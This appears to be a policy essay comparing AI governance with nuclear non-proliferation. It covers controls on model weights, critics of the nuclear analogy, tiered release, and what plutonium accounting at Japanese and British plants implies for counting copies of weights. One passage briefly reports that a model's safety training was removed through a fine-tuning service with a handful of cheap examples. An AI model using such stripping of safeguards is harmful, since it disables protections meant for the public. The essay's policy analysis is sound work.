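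Many critics would keep the power to block a model but put it into law. In its protest against the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to stop unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since proposed a common way to score jailbreaks. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others can find it. If officials had applied the first criterion in June, they would have had to compare Fable 5 with other available models before acting.

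Sexton wants mandatory vetting before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could do it, but its annual budget is $15 million and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million. Private auditors licensed by the government might be better protected from political pressure, though the companies they audited would be paying them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The secretary, whose office sent the June letters, would then decide whether to suspend or restrict the model.

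## The case against treating AI as a nuclear-style proliferation problem

Supporters of controls on weights, chips and access disagree about where to intervene, but they all aim, as nuclear policy does, to keep a dangerous ability in few hands. Lauren Kahn of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations reject this approach in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They think the comparison leads governments to expect too much from attempts to contain models and to neglect more practical measures.

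### Where the comparison breaks down

Kahn and Horowitz begin with the different uses of the two technologies. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI has uses in almost every industry, and even armed forces will often use it for tasks such as decision support. Kahn and Horowitz take seriously the risk that a model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but they regard AI as one aid among several. Having more physics PhDs would also make the job easier for a country, yet governments do not regulate degrees as they do weapons.

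Critics of the nuclear comparison also question whether suppliers can stop others from developing advanced AI. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce. Chips are the closest AI equivalent, but smugglers have taken advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies have good reason to learn to make their own, and better algorithms can reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

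The two technologies also differ in what a newcomer gains. A state's first nuclear weapon, however crude, changes its position at once, whereas the gains from AI grow with the quality of a state's systems. Kahn and Horowitz allow that superintelligence might be an exception.

Critics of the nuclear comparison describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Since AI has no such input, export controls can provide only a head start. And if open models slightly behind the best are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, even perfect controls on the best models would leave much of the important use unrestricted.

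Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that peaceful AI models cannot be separated from harmful ones, because a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They describe reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, which overstates how clear this distinction was for nuclear technology, since France uses the recovered plutonium in reactor fuel. Still, a supplier can sell a reactor without a reprocessing plant, whereas developers cannot yet reliably remove a model's dangerous knowledge and keep the rest.

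Defenders of controls can answer some of these objections. A physics degree takes years to earn and a graduate can do only one job at a time, but thousands of people can run copies of the same model at once. The point about gradual gains also supports delay. Delaying a state's first bomb by a year gives only a temporary advantage, but a rival that gets every new model a year late stays a year behind. Kahn and Horowitz accept that controls can provide such a lead, so their objection is much stronger against promises of permanent containment than against attempts to buy time.

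### Lessons researchers draw from nuclear history

Not all researchers who study nuclear history want to copy nuclear policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, covering the early years of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The review excludes works that discuss the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, so it omits some critics and cannot show how many researchers favour nuclear-style controls.

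Researchers disagree about secrecy. Katja Grace found that the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord pointed to Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that even wartime security would not keep key AI ideas from rivals for long. Zaidi and Dafoe warned that secrecy can damage both an organisation's decisions and the trust that cooperation needs. However, Ord's example concerns ideas, and RAND's case for guarding weights depends partly on files being easier to protect than ideas.

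An "IAEA for AI" is a popular proposal, but Hatz finds that most analyses of it also stress its limits. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, and its inspectors deal with physical material, whereas software is harder to monitor and changes quickly. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful, and thinks governments could make verifying an AI treaty about as manageable as nuclear verification if they concentrated on chips and developed the methods early.

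Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946 because it seemed to preserve American dominance. In their account, the NPT became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of weapons. They therefore consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers see a shared benefit in restraint.

The work on domestic regulation is the most optimistic. Some proposals draw on safety rules for nuclear power plants and would require developers to show they can keep particular risks below a set level. This is close to what Kahn and Horowitz want, since their preferred models include the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Someone can reject nuclear non-proliferation as a model for AI and still learn from nuclear safety.

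Hatz answers critics by pointing out that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a good defence of the research, but Kahn and Horowitz could accept it without changing their conclusion.

### Can controls on weights work?

Critics often fail to separate the claims that controls on weights cannot work, that they cost too much and that they concentrate power. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a control that fails to stop criminals can still be expensive for honest companies, and one that works perfectly can still give too much power to whoever runs it.

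Critics usually argue that controls cannot work because files are easy to copy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) compares model weights with encryption software, which the United States failed to keep from spreading abroad in the 1990s. The comparison works well for published weights but is weaker for unpublished ones, because a skilled programmer could write encryption software alone, whereas few organisations can afford to train a leading model.

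Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, makes a more precise objection in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes controls on the frontier, meaning the best models at any moment, from controls on a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. To show how falling costs make the second kind harder to enforce, she imagines a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching large enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

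Defenders of controls often reply that the controls would cover only the few most capable models, which addresses much of the worry about cost. But to keep the controls that narrow, regulators would have to lift them from older models as better ones appear, so the controls can only delay the spread of a dangerous ability.

Toner calls the delay before dangerous AI capabilities spread an "adaptation buffer", when governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She supports limited efforts to lengthen it, and finds that many advocates of non-proliferation, when pressed, want much the same thing, such as holding back open releases by a year or two. By her reading, Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, because they want to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely.

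#### Would restrictions drive users elsewhere?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions could make AI less safe. If governments limit open weights without offering a supervised alternative, he expects some people to use AI through unofficial channels and others to move to providers outside Western rules. The rest would depend more heavily on a few foreign cloud companies. In each case, regulators might see less of what people do with AI or have less control over it.

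The evidence for Gomes's argument is indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools that their organisations prohibited. Neither example measures what happens when a government restricts open weights, so Gomes has to infer it.

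At $30,000 a chip, the smuggling network's $160 million would also buy only about 5,300 H100s, which would need two years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. There may be many other such networks, but this one could not have supplied a leading developer.

The order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 comes closer to testing whether restrictions push customers to alternatives. According to Lawfare, the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate". Both companies had something to sell, so their announcements show that they expected customers to want alternatives, but not how many customers switched.

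Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. It predicts that limits on American open releases would send still more users to Chinese models. That is plausible, since those models are already available. But Chinese models reached that share while American companies were free to publish, so the figure cannot show how many more users a restriction would send to them. Many downloads also never lead to a working product.

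Gomes also argues that restricting downloads would miss part of the problem. He cites researchers who removed a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20, through OpenAI's service for customising closed models. Open and closed models share this weakness, but only a company that hosts the model can inspect a customer's examples and test the altered version.

Gomes concedes that licences, export controls and access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme abilities. But he argues that the benefit may disappear if no supervised alternative replaces what governments restrict. This is a weaker claim than saying that controls cannot work, and it supports pairing them with legitimate access.

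### What controls would cost

The case for open weights is mostly about what users can do with them. A customer who has the weights can adapt the model, keep private data in-house and change hosting companies. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* gives the example of harnesses, the software that fits a model to a particular job, as Claude Code does for programming. A closed provider will build only a limited number of harnesses, but anyone can build one for an open model.

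American companies made this case in a public letter in July 2026, when officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* (Miller, 2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other technology companies had signed. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*, OpenAI and Google soon signed too, but Anthropic and Amazon had not. The signatories have commercial interests. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run downloaded models. But OpenAI and Google lead in closed models, so their support suggests that the letter was about more than the business interests of open-model companies.

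The letter published by Microsoft (2026) acknowledges that modified versions of released weights are hard to trace. It opposes a ban because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need comparably capable models. Project Glasswing is a partial answer, but a small hospital or town government is unlikely to be among the roughly 50 organisations in such a programme.

A control on only the most capable models would leave most open-model activity alone. Hugging Face hosts more than two million public models, nearly all of them far from the frontier. The control could still do more harm than its narrow scope suggests, because businesses replacing an expensive closed model will often want one of the few best open ones, which are the most likely to cross a threshold.

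The companies' argument is also stronger against a ban than against safety testing. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says their developers should not be excused from reducing foreseeable risks. If anything, testing before release matters more for an open model, because the developer cannot withdraw it later.

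On 2 December, Dille reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) that the Business Software Alliance was pressing Congress to protect open models, partly because they lower the cost of AI across many industries.

### Who would gain power

A control can concentrate power even if it is cheap and effective. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, worry most about power concentrating in governments. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that rules against proliferation tend to expand. Open models are only months behind closed ones, so a government that wanted to keep a capability from spreading would have to license open releases and perhaps API access. Officials would then have a reason to ask for more controls whenever another model leaked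 or a new technology appeared. Kapoor and Narayanan want supporters of such rules to say in advance where they would stop.

Recent American policy gives them some support, since the June order on Fable 5 came only ten days after the president disclaimed mandatory licensing. Their nuclear comparison is less convincing. They write that governments did not have to rebuild the non-proliferation regime every few years, but the United States has been renegotiating the regime's terms with South Korea, Japan and others since the 1970s.

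Defenders of controls can answer that law can limit official power. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. When American officials license speech, courts generally require clear standards, a quick decision and prompt judicial review. The June order offered Anthropic little of this. A statute could provide these protections, but officials would still be tempted to favour friendly companies.

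#### Dependence on a few suppliers

For countries that cannot train their own models, foreign companies and the governments behind them may be a greater concern. Gomes's best data on this comes from a 2024 study, which found that only 30 countries had public cloud sites with GPUs and that China and the United States had 49 of the 101 sites. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance. A government without this equipment can download a smaller open model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local languages. If it can get AI only through an API, its data goes abroad and a foreign supplier can cut it off.

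Open weights reduce this dependence but do not end it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* points out that leading companies increasingly get their advantage from what surrounds the weights, such as hosting, safety tools and the skill to improve models quickly. Users also rely on developers to keep publishing new models. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that China was apparently considering export restrictions on its AI technology, including open-weight models. Under such restrictions, a ministry that had built its services on Qwen would keep its copy but might not get the next version.

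A narrow control would also leave these countries with the smaller models they can run on their own servers. It would still deny them the best models, and they would probably find this unfair, as governments did with nuclear policy. A supplier could offer guaranteed access in return, as Ford and Carter did with reactor fuel, but after June 2026 buyers would have reason to question the value of an American guarantee.

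### What the critics would do instead

Opponents of nuclear-style controls do not agree on a replacement. Gomes rejects restrictions on distribution but wants an international body with functions like the IAEA's, whereas Kahn and Horowitz think work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from better ideas. Under Gomes's plan, new chips would log large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines and regularly report their compliance with the rules. Several parties would have to agree before anyone could shut off a chip. The plan would still impose controls, but on hardware instead of model files, and much of the necessary technology is years from general use.

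Klyman and Piliero propose regulating conduct. They cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through hacking, and the Soviet-American agreement on incidents at sea, which restrained how navies behaved without limiting their ships. Such agreements can outlast changes in technology. They offer little protection against criminals and terrorists, who are not parties to them, so Klyman and Piliero also want developers to assess risks in secure facilities before deployment.

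#### Tiered release

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers decide how openly to release a model's weights based on how safe they can show it to be. Most models could remain open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as biomedical databases restrict access to genetic records. Other people could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. If no form of release was safe, the developer would keep the weights closed.

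This policy is more precise than a ban, and it answers the complaint that controls treat all open models alike. But it shares some of the weaknesses of other controls on weights. One careless or dishonest researcher could leak a restricted file to everyone. Developers would also need common standards, because one company can publish what another holds back. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic applied extra safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it might help with weapons, while DeepSeek published a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure that danger, so both decisions may have been reasonable, but nobody could tell without a shared test.

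They want government AI safety institutes to develop such tests and agree on them internationally. Until then, a tiered system would mostly restrain developers that were already careful.

#### Stronger defences

Kapoor and Narayanan mainly favor resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They point out that for years software tools have found vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders used them too and had better access to the systems they were testing. For biology, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

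Unlike controls on weights, these measures still work after a model has leaked, but they take time and money. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the American government has been slow to invest in protecting them. The early internet is not reassuring either, since teenagers could take down major websites before defences improved.

Defenders of controls can therefore accept the whole programme and still argue that controls are needed to hold off attackers while governments carry it out. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), which made an early case for such investment, describes adaptation as a complement to controls on what AI can do. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that testing before release could give defenders more time. But they warn governments against relying on that delay, because a single advance that made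 training much cheaper could end it before hospitals and power grids were ready.

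## Can every gram or every copy be accounted for?

Even a control that only delays a loss depends on someone noticing when it has failed. Inspectors at reprocessing plants check for losses through material accountancy, comparing the amount of plutonium in the records with the amount they can measure. AI developers could keep a similar inventory of their model weights. Files are much easier to count than plutonium, but a correct count is much weaker evidence that nothing has got out.

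### How much and how soon

The standard safeguards agreement under the NPT aims at "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", as quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The IAEA has defined both "timely" and "significant quantities" numerically. Its significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg, which includes material that would be lost in manufacturing a weapon, so a finished bomb can contain less.

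How soon inspectors should notice a loss depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal weapon parts. The IAEA estimates these times by assuming that the state has its workshops ready and has already built and tested the rest of the weapon. Wohlstetter had warned about a state in much the same position.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
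|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from powder or solution | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The detection goals come from *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005) by Edwin Lyman, a senior scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists. The IAEA may accept longer detection periods in a country that has adopted the Additional Protocol and where it has found no undeclared nuclear activity. Japan meets both conditions, so inspectors may not apply the one-month goal to its plants, though it is still a useful yardstick for them.

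### The accounts of a reprocessing plant

The operator divides the plant into areas and keeps a running account of the plutonium in each. At intervals, usually once a year, staff clear out the equipment as far as they can and measure what is there. The difference between the account and the measurement is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

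Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kg, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. Its records then show 520 kg. If staff measure 517 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. IAEA inspectors examine the records, take their own samples and repeat some of the measurements.

In a store of sealed fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero because staff can count the assemblies. A reprocessing plant handles plutonium as liquid and powder. Some of it sticks to equipment or goes into waste, and every measurement has some error. The IAEA therefore expects a nonzero MUF at such a plant. A negative figure means that staff measured more plutonium than the records showed. A small loss on paper isn't proof that anyone took plutonium, and because errors can cancel out, some could have been taken even if the records balance perfectly.

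The accounts are least certain at the start of the process. Reactor operators calculate how much plutonium their spent fuel contains, but the reprocessing plant can measure it accurately only after dissolving the fuel. The gap between the two figures is called the shipper/receiver difference.

### The smallest loss that accounting can detect

In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated how well accounting would work at Rokkasho, which Japan was then planning. As Lyman reports, Miller used a formula for E, the smallest loss that inspectors could expect to detect from the accounts:

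E = 3.29σA

Here σ is the relative error in measuring what enters and leaves the plant, and A is the amount of plutonium that passes through between inventories. The factor 3.29 comes from two requirements. If nothing is missing, the alarm should go off no more than 5 percent of the time, which puts its threshold 1.645 standard deviations above zero. If there is a real loss, the alarm should go off 95 percent of the time, so the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold.

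Miller assumed one inventory a year and an error of 1 percent, then the international standard for reprocessing plants. E, the smallest loss that would be detected 95 percent of the time, came to 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities of 8 kg each. That implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year, a standard deviation of about 75 kg and an alarm threshold of about 123 kg. If 8 kg were missing, the alarm would go off about 6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if nothing were missing. Yearly accounts alone would therefore be almost useless for detecting the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium.

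Better measurements would reduce E, but Rokkasho would need an error of about 0.03 percent, about thirty times better than now, to detect 8 kg with one inventory a year. *Volume Measurement System for Plutonium Nitrate Solution and its Uncertainty* (Hosoma, 2010) describes a tank measurement system at a Japanese plant that kept its systematic error below 0.1 percent and its random error below 0.15 percent for fifteen years. Those figures cover only the volume of liquid. The operator also has to measure how much plutonium the liquid contains and estimate how much has gone into waste.

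Shirley Johnson, who once led the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, acknowledged in 2006 that even an overall error of 0.7 to 0.8 percent would be far too large to meet the 8 kg goal, according to Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman's *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (2014). On Miller's assumptions, that error would still put E at about 170 to 200 kg.

More frequent inventories would also reduce E, because less plutonium would pass through the plant between them. With weekly inventories, Miller's formula puts E at a little under 5 kg. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, leaving no time to operate. Operators can instead estimate the plutonium inside the equipment while it runs, a method called near-real-time accountancy. These estimates have their own errors, which Miller's formula leaves out. Kuperman and colleagues cite an uncertainty of 6 percent for one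 measuring system at Rokkasho.

More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. With three checks a month and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a plant would have nearly two a year. Each one interrupts work, and Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who get too many may ignore the alarms or switch the system off. Lyman thinks the IAEA should accept more false alarms, as airports did after the attacks of September 2001, because the loss of even one bomb's worth of material could be catastrophic.

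For a time the IAEA used E as its accounting standard, on the grounds that this was what the instruments could achieve. Its 1991 criteria no longer mentioned that standard. Some people saw the omission as a sign of higher ambitions, but Lyman suspects it may have hidden how poor the results were.

### Discrepancies at Tokai and Thorp

Japan's plutonium fuel plant at Tokai opened in 1988, and its operators soon noticed powder building up in the sealed boxes where staff handled the material. They installed a system to measure the residue in place, but its uncertainty was about 15 percent. By 1994 the plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) had grown to about 69 kg. Even if all of this was residue, the measurement could be off by more than 10 kg, so the IAEA could not exclude with 95 percent confidence that a significant quantity was missing.

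The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the boxes and measure the powder directly. The operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made the discrepancy public in 1994. The operator then shut the plant, spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing the boxes, and announced in November 1996, more than two years after the disclosure, that MUF was below 10 kg. The remainder could still have exceeded one significant quantity.

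The older reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger discrepancy. In January 2003 Japan admitted that since 1977 the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the spent fuel it received should have contained, a shortfall of nearly 3 percent. A few months later Japan revised the shortfall to 59 kg, attributing 106 kg of the original figure to liquid waste, 12 kg to pieces of the metal tubes that hold the fuel, and 29 kg to radioactive decay. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, since plutonium in waste is hard to measure. Even the revised figure is more than seven significant quantities.

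The inspectors had found evidence of the measurement problem after arranging to sample the plant's liquid waste in 1996. The results, which they gave Japan in 1998, differed from the operator's declarations. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reported that the agency "remains confident" that nobody had diverted the plutonium. The case shows the value of independent measurements, although the inspectors obtained these about two decades after the plant opened.

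At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield, a pipe leading to an accountancy tank leaked for about eight months before anyone noticed. About 83 cubic metres of liquid collected inside the plant, containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities. The first sign of the leak was an unexplained shipper/receiver difference that the plant's safeguards department noticed in March 2005. Several safety instruments were out of order. Staff confirmed the leak a month later, and the public learned of it on 9 May.

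Accounting therefore found a problem that the safety equipment had missed, but far too slowly to meet a one-month goal. Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, was supposed to meet the same goal at Thorp, and there is no sign that its inspectors noticed the leak sooner. In 2001 Euratom and the plant's operator had described near-real-time accountancy there as "fully operational". After the leak, the operator wrote that its accounting system was not designed to follow material in real time.

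Records can also understate what is in a plant. When a French fuel plant at Cadarache closed in 2004, its operator expected to find about 8 kg of plutonium left in the equipment. By October 2009 the clean-up crew had collected 22 kg and thought the total might reach 39 kg.

Nobody found that plutonium from any of these plants had gone into a weapon. Residue, waste, poor estimates and a leak account for most of the discrepancies. But ordinary errors were as large as several bombs' worth of plutonium and took months or years to explain, so inspectors could not have treated each discrepancy as proof of theft. They need other evidence to tell an accounting problem from a real loss.

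### What inspectors add to the accounts

Inspectors designed their work at Rokkasho with these limits in mind. In *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, a study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Ehinger and Johnson (2009) write that specialists had always known that measurements alone could not reliably detect the loss of a significant quantity at a commercial plant. The IAEA therefore also looks for evidence that the operator is running the plant as declared.

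Rokkasho has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. Some instruments track the level and density of liquid in the tanks, so inspectors can compare its movements with the operator's declarations. Seals and cameras help them confirm that nobody has disturbed material they have already measured. Inspectors also take samples at short notice and check the material inside the plant about every ten days, instead of waiting for the yearly inventory. They share an on-site laboratory with the Japanese authorities.

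These records are most useful when they come from several sources. At a small German plant that closed in 1990, inspectors copied readings from the paper charts of 25 tanks. The charts belonged to the operator, but to deceive the inspectors it would have had to make many separate records agree. At Rokkasho the IAEA also has its own sensors, although it shares many systems with the operator or the Japanese government. Checking that nobody could tamper with the shared systems was difficult and expensive, and Ehinger and Johnson recommend independent systems wherever possible.

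They give the most weight to early design review. Operators once did not have to notify the IAEA until six months before a plant opened, when it was too late to change much. The agency began work on Rokkasho in 1987, before construction started, but design changes were still difficult because the operator had already signed contracts and inspectors did not yet know exactly what they would need. During testing, inspectors found that a fault in the main accountancy tank was distorting its readings, and the operator had to cut away part of the equipment to fix it.

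Cameras and sensors cannot watch every pipe and valve, and inspectors spend a lot of time reviewing the pictures. Ehinger and Johnson consider trained inspectors inside the plant more valuable than any of the instruments. Kuperman and colleagues accept that surveillance helps but insist that it cannot replace better accounting. They would stop construction of new fuel plants until safeguards can meet the goals set for them.

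The critics are right that the accounts cannot meet the 8 kg goal at a large plant. The whole system is harder to assess, because no formula like E combines cameras, seals, samples and inspectors' judgement into one number. Much also depends on the operator's cooperation, which the team that designed Rokkasho's safeguards called the most important factor in their success. Japan cooperates, but a government planning to build a weapon might not.

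### Japan's recent figures

Japan publishes the discrepancies in its plutonium accounts every year. According to the Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), its reprocessing plants had a MUF of 3.2 kg in 2025, while its fuel fabrication plant had an apparent gain of 0.5 kg. Two years earlier, the Cabinet Office's *The Status Report of Plutonium Management in Japan* (2024) reported losses of 1.0 kg and 0.3 kg. All four figures are well below a significant quantity.

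They are a weak test, however, because Japan separated no plutonium in either year. Most of the 3,781 kg at its reprocessing plants stayed where it was, and accounting is easier when little material moves. Small losses can also add up over several years, as noted in *Data* by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese group that opposes nuclear power.

A better test comes from 2007, when Rokkasho was reprocessing real fuel in trials. It separated 1,880 kg of plutonium that year with a MUF of only 1.3 kg, according to figures published by CNIC. This is encouraging, but with a 1 percent measurement error, E for 1,880 kg would be about 62 kg, so the small MUF could partly reflect errors that cancelled out. The published balance also begins at the separation stage, so it omits the comparison with incoming spent fuel, where the 206 kg discrepancy at Tokai arose.

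Nobody will know for some time how Rokkasho performs at full capacity. Jiji Press' *Japan White Paper Highlights Importance of Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2026) reported in June that the government wants construction finished by the end of fiscal 2026, in March 2027. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expected the plant to recover no plutonium in that fiscal year.

### Counting copies of a model

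A developer that keeps a careful inventory of its weights has none of these measurement problems. Files do not stick to pipes or decay, and software can check that a file is unaltered by calculating a short code from its contents. An auditor could therefore count exactly how many copies are on the machines that the developer has declared.

For unreleased model parameters, also called weights, Appendix 4.2 of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* calls for "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations". A developer can provide this by keeping a secure internal register of every device and location that holds them. Since developers save many checkpoints during training, a complete register would have to include those as well as the finished model.

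Applying the MUF equation to this register would not reveal a stolen copy. Suppose a developer starts the month with 12 copies, makes 5 more and deletes 3. The register shows 14, an auditor finds 14, and the discrepancy is zero. If someone had also made an unauthorised copy and taken it away, the auditor would still find 14, because the original file would still be there and the new one would be on a device that the register does not list.

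Material accountancy works because removing plutonium from a plant always reduces the true stock inside, even if measurement errors hide the loss. According to the formula for E, an inventory with no measurement error could detect any loss, however small. But copying a file leaves the original in place, so even an exact count cannot detect the copying.

A register is still useful. If a listed drive disappears, the count will be short. If an auditor finds a copy on an unlisted machine, it is either the result of a security breach or the kind of forgotten copy that worried RAND's researchers. A register can also show whether the number of copies is growing and who is responsible for each. But accounting for every listed copy doesn't rule out unlisted ones.

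The difference also affects what investigators can do later. At Tokai, inspectors could sample waste from earlier years, and the fuel plant's operator could open its boxes and recover the powder, because the plutonium was still there to measure. If a developer suspects that someone copied its weights two years ago, measuring the remaining files will not help. The developer needs records from that time, and if nobody kept them, there may be no way to find out.

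### What access records and inspections can establish

Appendix 4.2 does not rely on the register alone. It also asks developers to:

- control access to every device that stores weights, with an alert if anyone copies them to a device the company does not manage;
- encrypt weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only in temporary memory for legitimate use;
- run models on hardware that protects the weights while they are in use, where appropriate;
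- restrict entry to data centres and inspect them regularly for unauthorised people or devices.

Appendix 4.3 adds a review, at least every six months, of which people and programs may access the weights. These measures are closer to the cameras and seals at Rokkasho than to its material accounting, because they are meant to detect copying or the access that would make it possible. Rokkasho's inspectors use surveillance to strengthen their accounting, but anyone checking model weights would have to rely almost entirely on surveillance.

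Access records can show who opened a file, when, and from which machine. They are better evidence if the storage system, the network and the building's entry system keep separate records, because a false entry in one is likely to conflict with the others, as at the German plant with its 25 charts. An investigator could show that an employee used the weights at a certain time and that a large transfer followed. But a lack of suspicious entries is reassuring only if the records cover every route to the file and nobody could have altered them.

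False alarms from legitimate activity can also hide the important alerts. A reprocessing plant with one material balance a year and a 5 percent false-alarm rate would have a false alarm about once in twenty years. At the same rate, a developer whose systems made 1,000 legitimate copies a day would have 50 false alarms a day. The developer would need much more precise alerts or far fewer copies. Having fewer copies is more dependable, because a named person can then approve each planned transfer in advance.

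A limit on outgoing data can give firmer evidence because it restricts how much could have left. At one gigabyte a day, a file the size of Trinity Large would take more than two years to transfer. If inspectors confirmed that a storage site's only outside connection had such a limit, they could rule out, without reading access records, that a complete copy had left through it in any one month. This is perhaps the closest equivalent to a material balance, though it concerns the flow of data rather than the stock of plutonium.

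The calculation covers only the connections that inspectors have checked, and the data that could leave adds up over time, as small yearly discrepancies in plutonium do. A site that serves millions of customers needs much more outgoing capacity than a store of old checkpoints, so its limit on outgoing data would have to be looser. Inspectors could therefore offer the strongest assurance about weights that few people use.

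*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion when considering how to monitor people's use of a model. A monitor would have to cover every running copy, so the paper suggests keeping the weights in a small number of places, such as the data centre that trained the model and perhaps a few others. Another country would also have to be able to verify that security there was good enough to stop insiders, which would be difficult even between friendly governments.

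Developers currently mostly check themselves. The register in Appendix 4.2 is internal, and Appendix 4.5 calls for outside security reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate. An outside inspectorate would have to choose, as the IAEA did at Rokkasho, between trusting the operator's instruments and paying for its own. It would also save money by stating its needs before companies finish their data centres. Most of Rokkasho's monitoring systems originally had few protections against false data, and adding them later raised the total cost significantly.

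*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that nuclear inspection gets its authority from physical checks, such as counting centrifuges or detecting traces of material, and that nothing equivalent exists for AI capabilities. A test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove it lacks one. Inventories of weights have a similar weakness, since an auditor can confirm a copy exists but cannot prove there are no others.

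In June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful use during 2025 because it had found "no indications" of diversion or undeclared activity. That finding does not prove that none occurred, but the agency also had yearly measurements, which would have shown a large enough loss. An AI inspector could truthfully report finding no sign that weights had left through the monitored connections during a given period. To say that no other copy existed anywhere, the inspector would have to trust that the monitoring had been complete since the developer first saved the file.

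## Can a loss be reversed, and can the controlled point be bypassed?

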